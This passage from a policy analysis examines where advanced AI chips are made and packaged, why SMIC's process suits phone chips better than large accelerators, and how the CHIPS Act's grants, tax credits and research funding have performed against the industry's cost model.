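For AI, China is further behind than the table suggests. TechInsights' *Can China even build data center AI chips?* (2026) concludes that N+3 works for phone processors but not for large data center chips, because too few of them would come out free of defects. A simple model shows why. If defects fall at random with density D, the share of good chips of area A is

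yield = e^(−D × A)

At an illustrative density of 0.5 defects per square centimeter, a 1 cm² phone chip has a yield of 61%, while an 8 cm² accelerator has a yield of 2%. Manufacturers can save many flawed accelerators by switching off the damaged parts, but a process that is good enough for phone chips can still be far too poor for data center accelerators. Huawei's Ascend accelerators have used SMIC's older 7 nm process, N+2.

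### Where AI chips are made and packaged

Taiwan is still the center of production, but it no longer makes every advanced accelerator. Marquez (2025), in *TSMC Arizona now produces Nvidia's next-gen Blackwell chips for AI, supercomputers*, reported that TSMC was ramping up production of Blackwell wafers at its Phoenix site. As of December 5, 2026, according to GeekRadar's *TSMC breaks ground on its fifth Arizona fab* (2026), the first Arizona fab had been producing N4 chips in volume since late 2024, and TSMC planned to start volume production of 3 nm chips in the second half of 2027 and 2 nm chips by the end of the decade.

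The finished wafers still need packaging, which for AI chips usually means TSMC's CoWoS method. CoWoS places the computing chips next to stacks of fast memory on a shared base so data can move between them quickly. Borecraft's *TSMC's Arizona fab is finally profitable after $1.25B in losses* (2026), a blog post drafted with AI assistance, says that Arizona's wafers still flew to Taiwan for packaging in May. This fits GeekRadar's more recent account that TSMC only began early work on its first Arizona packaging plant in 2026. Intel has a rival method, EMIB-T, but Chang reports that it faces yield problems.

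Taiwan's government expects the main chip production to stay in Taiwan. On July 2, 2026, Taiwan's economy minister, Kung Ming-hsin, responded to President Trump's claim that the United States could have 50% of the chip market. Kung said that TSMC had announced 16 plants in Taiwan and that the United States would never build as many, according to ANI's *TSMC Taiwan Capacity Unrivaled by US* (2026).

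CNA's Chinese-language report, *經長：台積電在台灣將建16座廠 美國怎麼蓋都達不到* (2026), says the 16 plants in Taiwan are under construction or planned and include packaging plants. TSMC lists six fabs and two packaging plants for Arizona, and later in July it announced several more of each. The difference in the number of buildings is therefore smaller than Kung implied. Kung is probably still right about capacity, because Taiwan's new plants will add to the large fabs already running there.

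Two weeks later, after TSMC announced a further $100 billion investment in the United States, Taiwan's cabinet said it would work to keep the company's most advanced technology in Taiwan (Focus Taiwan, *TSMC's most advanced technology to remain in Taiwan*, 2026).

### Whether American fabs would reduce the risk

Supporters argue that a fab in Arizona would keep running through a blockade or earthquake in Taiwan. They can cite the first fab's yields, which City of Phoenix's *TSMC announces additional $100 billion investment in Arizona* says are comparable to those in Taiwan, though that comes from TSMC's own background material. The fab's node is also recent enough to make accelerators that data centers use now. In an emergency, TSMC could move some of its Arizona capacity from phones to AI. There is capacity to move, since Apple alone expects more than 100 million chips from the site in 2026.

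Some doubt that this would be enough. The US-Taiwan Business Council expected subsidized American fabs to "bend the curve slightly". Arizona's wafers would pile up unfinished without advanced packaging outside Taiwan, and the fabs would have trouble moving to newer nodes without TSMC's researchers in Taiwan. Some people in Taiwan also fear that the expansion will weaken the silicon shield, because the United States would have less reason to defend the island if it relied less on Taiwanese chips.

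American fabs reduce the damage from a cutoff, while the silicon shield is supposed to make a cutoff less likely. The reduction seems real but modest at present, and the effect on the chance of war is unknown. Local packaging would probably do more for AI supply in the next few years than another fab, since it would make the existing Arizona wafers usable in a crisis. According to GeekRadar, TSMC's December 2026 announcement did not specify which chips the Arizona packaging lines will handle or when.

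## The case for fab subsidies and the record of the CHIPS Act

The commission's case for subsidies depends on cost. Companies will build few fabs in the United States if the same fab is much cheaper in Taiwan, and government subsidies account for part of the difference. The 2020 SIA/BCG report by Varas and colleagues provided the numbers for this argument.

### The cost model

They compared fabs by total cost of ownership, which is the cost of building a fab and running it for ten years, minus government incentives. Their example for advanced logic was a 5 nm fab that cost about $20 billion to build and $10 billion to run, averaged across the countries they studied. Incentives cut that $30 billion by between $5 billion and $11 billion, depending on the country.

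By this measure, an American fab cost about 30% more than one in Taiwan, South Korea or Singapore, and up to 50% more than one in China. Incentives accounted for 40% to 70% of the gap, and labor, utilities and construction for most of the rest. Equipment is about half of the capital cost but added little to the gap, because the same few suppliers sell it everywhere.

These estimates are hard to check because they come from BCG's own analysis for an interested party, and no company had yet built a 5 nm fab in the United States. The report's six survey respondents rated the United States well on talent, existing sites and intellectual property protection, and badly on labor costs and incentives, though chip companies have an obvious reason to say that incentives matter.

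The model next ranked countries by cost to predict where companies would build. It assumed that an American fab could cost 5% to 10% more than an Asian one and still be attractive, because of the country's other strengths. It gave these forecasts:

| New federal program | New US fabs, 2020–2030 | US share of capacity, 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 9 | about 10% |
| $20 billion | 14 | about 12% |
| $50 billion | 19 | 13–14% |

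The first $20 billion therefore buys five extra fabs at $4 billion each, and the next $30 billion buys five more at $6 billion each. Both prices are probably too low, because the model is based on the assumption that the new money goes only to fabs that companies would not otherwise have built. In a real program, officials can't reliably identify those fabs, and any money they spend on the nine that companies would have built anyway adds no capacity.

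### The commission's request, tested against the model

The commission asked for a 40% refundable investment tax credit, open to firms from allied countries because TSMC and Samsung led the industry. It also asked for about $12 billion over five years for microelectronics research.

The SIA/BCG figures allow a rough test of the 40%. American incentives were near the bottom of the range, so a logic fab in the United States would have cost about $25 billion over ten years. BCG put Taiwan's cost at 78% of the American cost, or $19.5 billion, so the gap to close is about $5.5 billion.

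| Credit on $20 billion of capital cost | Value of credit | US cost after credit | Compared with Taiwan |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | $25 billion | 28% higher |
| 25% | $5 billion | $20 billion | 3% higher |
| 35% | $7 billion | $18 billion | 8% lower |
| 40% | $8 billion | $17 billion | 13% lower |

A 25% credit would have been enough by the industry's own standard. The commission's 40% credit would bring the US cost well below Taiwan's and roughly level with China's, which is about $17 billion in the model. The example favors the credit by treating the whole $20 billion as eligible and assuming that Taiwan wouldn't respond with larger incentives.

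### What Congress did

Congress had started work on fab subsidies before the commission reported. The defense authorization act for fiscal year 2021, enacted in January 2021, authorized the Commerce Department to fund fabs and chip research but provided no money. The idea of a tax credit also predated the report. Congress's 2020 bill, the *CHIPS for America Act*, opens with one. SIA (2025) likewise dates the program's conception to the first Trump administration.

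The commission endorsed a policy that was already moving through Congress. The Congressional Research Service's *Semiconductor Fabrication Facilities Funded by the CHIPS Act* (2026) attributes the later law to lawmakers' concerns about competition with China, military supply and pandemic shortages, and does not mention the commission. The commission's report may have helped persuade some members, but there is little evidence that it changed the outcome.

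The CHIPS Act of August 2022 provided $39 billion for manufacturing incentives, $11 billion for research, and a 25% investment tax credit. The research money was close to what the commission had requested. The credit was 15 percentage points below the commission's request, but companies could combine it with a grant.

*Information on Projects Funded to Strengthen U.S. Supply Chain* (2025), an audit by Congress's Government Accountability Office, found that the median award covered 14.2% of a project's capital cost. With the 25% credit, a typical project could receive about 39%, nearly the 40% that the commission wanted. Awards ranged from 4.6% to 38.8% of capital cost.

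Congress also let foreign companies apply, provided they spent the money in the United States. TSMC received $6.6 billion in direct funding and $5 billion in loans, the largest package of any company. Samsung received $4.7 billion.

### Changes since 2025

In March 2025 President Trump urged Congress to "get rid of" the CHIPS Act and argued that tariffs were a better way to attract fabs. Congress instead raised the tax credit to 35% later that year. To qualify, a company must begin construction by December 31, 2026.

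Senators John Cornyn of Texas and Mark Kelly of Arizona, whose states host large Samsung and TSMC sites, introduced a bill on November 19, 2026 to extend that deadline by five years. The bill was in the Senate Finance Committee in late November, according to the Korean news report *관세로 압박하고 세액공제 연장 추진…美 반도체 투자 유치 총력* (박, 2026).

The administration also renegotiated the grants. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told senators that 4% or less of a project's value seemed a more appropriate award. TSMC and Micron got under that level by announcing larger investments, without giving up any grant money, and Micron received an extra $275 million.

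Intel's deal changed the most. In August 2025 the government took a 9.9% stake in the company in return for $8.9 billion, made up of the $5.7 billion still unpaid from Intel's award and $3.2 billion from a separate program for secure military chips. The government can buy another 5% cheaply if Intel gives up majority control of its manufacturing business. This term should discourage a sale, which fits the commission's wish for domestic sources of advanced chips.

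In exchange, Intel no longer has to meet the remaining construction and production milestones. GAO's *Commerce Needs Plan to Meet CHIPS for America R&D Requirements* (2026) explains that Commerce now counts all six Intel projects as complete, because the company has spent an amount equal to its award. One of the six is an Ohio fab that Intel doesn't expect to open until 2030.

The government's stake in Intel has been an excellent investment so far. It was worth $44.6 billion on July 15, 2026, so the paper gain exceeds all the direct funding Commerce has awarded. But a higher share price is poor evidence that the subsidy produced more chips, and the government gave up its main way to make Intel finish the fabs.

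More recent awards have gone to different kinds of projects. Seven of the nine projects that Commerce added between August 2025 and July 2026 produce materials such as rare earth magnets and refined metals. Cytera (2026), in *US Chips Policy Gains In Intelligence*, describes a broader move in Washington from subsidizing foundries to supporting everything that AI computing needs.

### Awards, fabs and delays

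By July 2026 Commerce had awarded about $31.7 billion in direct funding to 24 companies for 49 projects. It had paid out $13.1 billion by April. Intel received $7.9 billion of that, mostly under the revised deal, and all the other companies together received about $5 billion.

Those other companies had completed 24 milestones, all by their contractual due dates. Another 125 were in progress, nine of them past the date the company had expected to finish. That is a decent record, although the due dates allow more time than the expected dates and most of the work is still to come, with the last project due in 2033.

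The clearest success is TSMC's first Arizona fab, which Commerce certified as complete in June 2025. Several other large projects slipped, as the Congressional Research Service's account shows:

| Project | Original date | Revised date | Reasons given |
|---|---|---|---|
| TSMC, Arizona, first fab | 2024 | 2025 | Too few workers able to install equipment |
| TSMC, Arizona, second fab | 2026 | 2028, then 2027 | Uncertain federal funding; later, AI demand sped it up |
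| Samsung, Taylor, Texas | 2024 | 2025 (as announced in 2023) | Slow award, according to industry media |
| Intel, New Albany, Ohio | 2026 | 2030 | Business needs and market demand |
| Micron, Clay, New York | 2028 | Third quarter of 2030 | Labor and supply shortages |

TSMC began volume production at the first fab in late 2024, ahead of its revised date. Some of the other delays were the government's fault. Commerce announced its first final award in September 2024, more than two years after the law passed, and both Samsung and TSMC postponed fabs while they waited.

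Company plans have grown much faster than finished capacity. ABC News' *Trump heads to Arizona next week for a high-stakes expansion* (2026) reports that TSMC added $100 billion in July 2026, bringing its planned American investment to $265 billion. In early December, the White House gave a total of $365 billion, according to EconoTimes' *Trump breaks ground on TSMC chipmaking expansion in Arizona* (2026). The extra $100 billion could be a new pledge or a double count of July's. Both totals are planned spending over many years, so neither measures results.

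### What the projections imply

In their 2024 report, SIA and BCG projected that American capacity would triple between 2022 and 2032, but that the country's share of world capacity would rise only from 10% to 14%. Without the CHIPS Act, they expected that share to fall to 8%.

Tripling moves the share so little because other countries are building too. If world capacity grows by a factor g, then

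10% × 3 ÷ g = 14%, so g ≈ 2.1

World capacity would more than double over the same ten years. Even if no other country added capacity, tripling American capacity would raise the American share to 25%, not 30%, because new American fabs also add to the world total.

In the industry's projection without the law, the US has 8% of world capacity in 2032. By the same arithmetic, American capacity would still have grown by a factor of about 8% × 2.1 ÷ 10% ≈ 1.7. So about a third of the projected growth would have happened without the law, if world capacity were the same in both cases. This fraction is approximate because the shares are rounded.

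The forecasts for advanced logic are higher and matter more for AI. *US Semiconductor Manufacturing Tax Credits Must Be Extended and Broadened* (2025), from the technology policy think tank ITIF, cites a forecast that the US will have 28% of world capacity below 10 nm by 2032, up from almost nothing in 2022. The Commerce Department expects a 20% US share of leading-edge logic manufacturing by 2030. The gap between 14% overall and 28% for advanced logic reflects how award funding was allocated, with 59% for leading-edge logic as of January 2025.

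Both forecasts depend on companies finishing fabs roughly on time. The 2030 forecast looks less reliable, because Intel's Ohio fab would contribute very little by then even on its current schedule.

### Whether the subsidies work

It is difficult to tell how much of the investment would have come without the subsidies. TSMC announced its Arizona project in May 2020 and began building before the CHIPS Act passed, yet it received $2.9 billion for the first fab. Critics can reasonably say that this money paid for a project already under way.

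But companies may have started projects before the law passed partly because they expected a subsidy. The Congressional Research Service cites a 2026 working paper from the National Bureau of Economic Research that found chip firms began hiring in anticipation of federal money as early as June 2021, when the Senate passed an earlier bill. The delays at Samsung and TSMC also suggest that the money affected timing, although a company negotiating for a grant has good reason to say that it did.

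Grants explain little of TSMC's later expansion. The company's $6.6 billion grant is about 2.5% of the $265 billion it has pledged, and it attributed the faster schedule for its second fab to AI demand. Trump credits tariffs. The tax credit is a more plausible influence than the grants because it grows with the investment. Corrado, Pardo and Spector (2026) reported in *President Trump speaks at TSMC groundbreaking ceremony in north Phoenix* that TSMC broke ground on the fifth phase of its Arizona site on December 4, 2026, 27 days before the deadline for the 35% credit. The timing could be a coincidence, but it is what you would expect if the credit affected at least when companies start building.

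The industry prefers to cite total investment. By November 2026, companies had announced plans to invest more than $825 billion across over 160 projects. This total is weak evidence for the subsidies because it includes plans that companies may never carry out and does not separate the investment that the law caused from investment that would have happened anyway.

Because the credit grows with investment, it is also expensive. If $100 billion of new investment qualifies at 35%, the government gives up $35 billion in revenue, nearly as much as the CHIPS Act's whole manufacturing fund. In *CHIPS Act Tax Credit*, a post for the libertarian Cato Institute, Michel (2026) urges Congress to let the credit expire, calling this the easiest way to stop subsidizing data centers and the AI buildout.

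Michel's argument is stronger now than it would have been in 2020. World chip sales in March 2026 were 79% higher than a year earlier, so chipmakers have strong reason to build without help. But high demand doesn't give them a reason to build in the United States, and the cost gap with Asia probably remains. Pat Gelsinger, the former head of Intel, argues that tariffs give companies that reason, while the credit makes the investment affordable. He wants Congress to extend the credit to 2032, because a fab takes years to plan and a short deadline mostly helps projects that are nearly ready.

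The case for a credit of some size seems fairly good, but the case for 35% is weaker. In the worked example, 25% was enough to bring an American logic fab close to Taiwan's cost. A higher rate makes sense if American construction has turned out much more expensive than BCG estimated, and supporters of an extension would have a stronger case if they showed that it has.

A shortage of workers may constrain some projects more than a shortage of money. SIA projected that 67,000 jobs in American chip design and manufacturing, 58% of the new positions between 2023 and 2030, would go unfilled. A tax credit does little directly to train workers. The CHIPS awards included $296 million for training and other workforce activities, but companies had received only $11.2 million of it by April 2026. TSMC, however, opened its Arizona fab after settling a dispute with the state's construction unions in December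 2023 by supporting a training program and bringing some specialists from abroad.

The government's record on research and packaging is much worse. Congress provided $11 billion for research, nearly as much as the commission had asked for. Commerce has canceled awards worth $7.8 billion of that, and by mid-2026 it had spent about $507 million, or 5% of the total.

The cancellations included the award for the National Semiconductor Technology Center, which was supposed to bring companies and government together on chip research. Commerce also canceled or paused the awards under its advanced packaging program, even though the country relies on Taiwan for that step. The manufacturing fund does support some packaging plants. The largest, Amkor's in Arizona, is now expected to start in 2028 instead of 2027. Commerce has accepted GAO's recommendation that it produce a plan and timeline for the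 packaging program. GAO wants both by August 2027.
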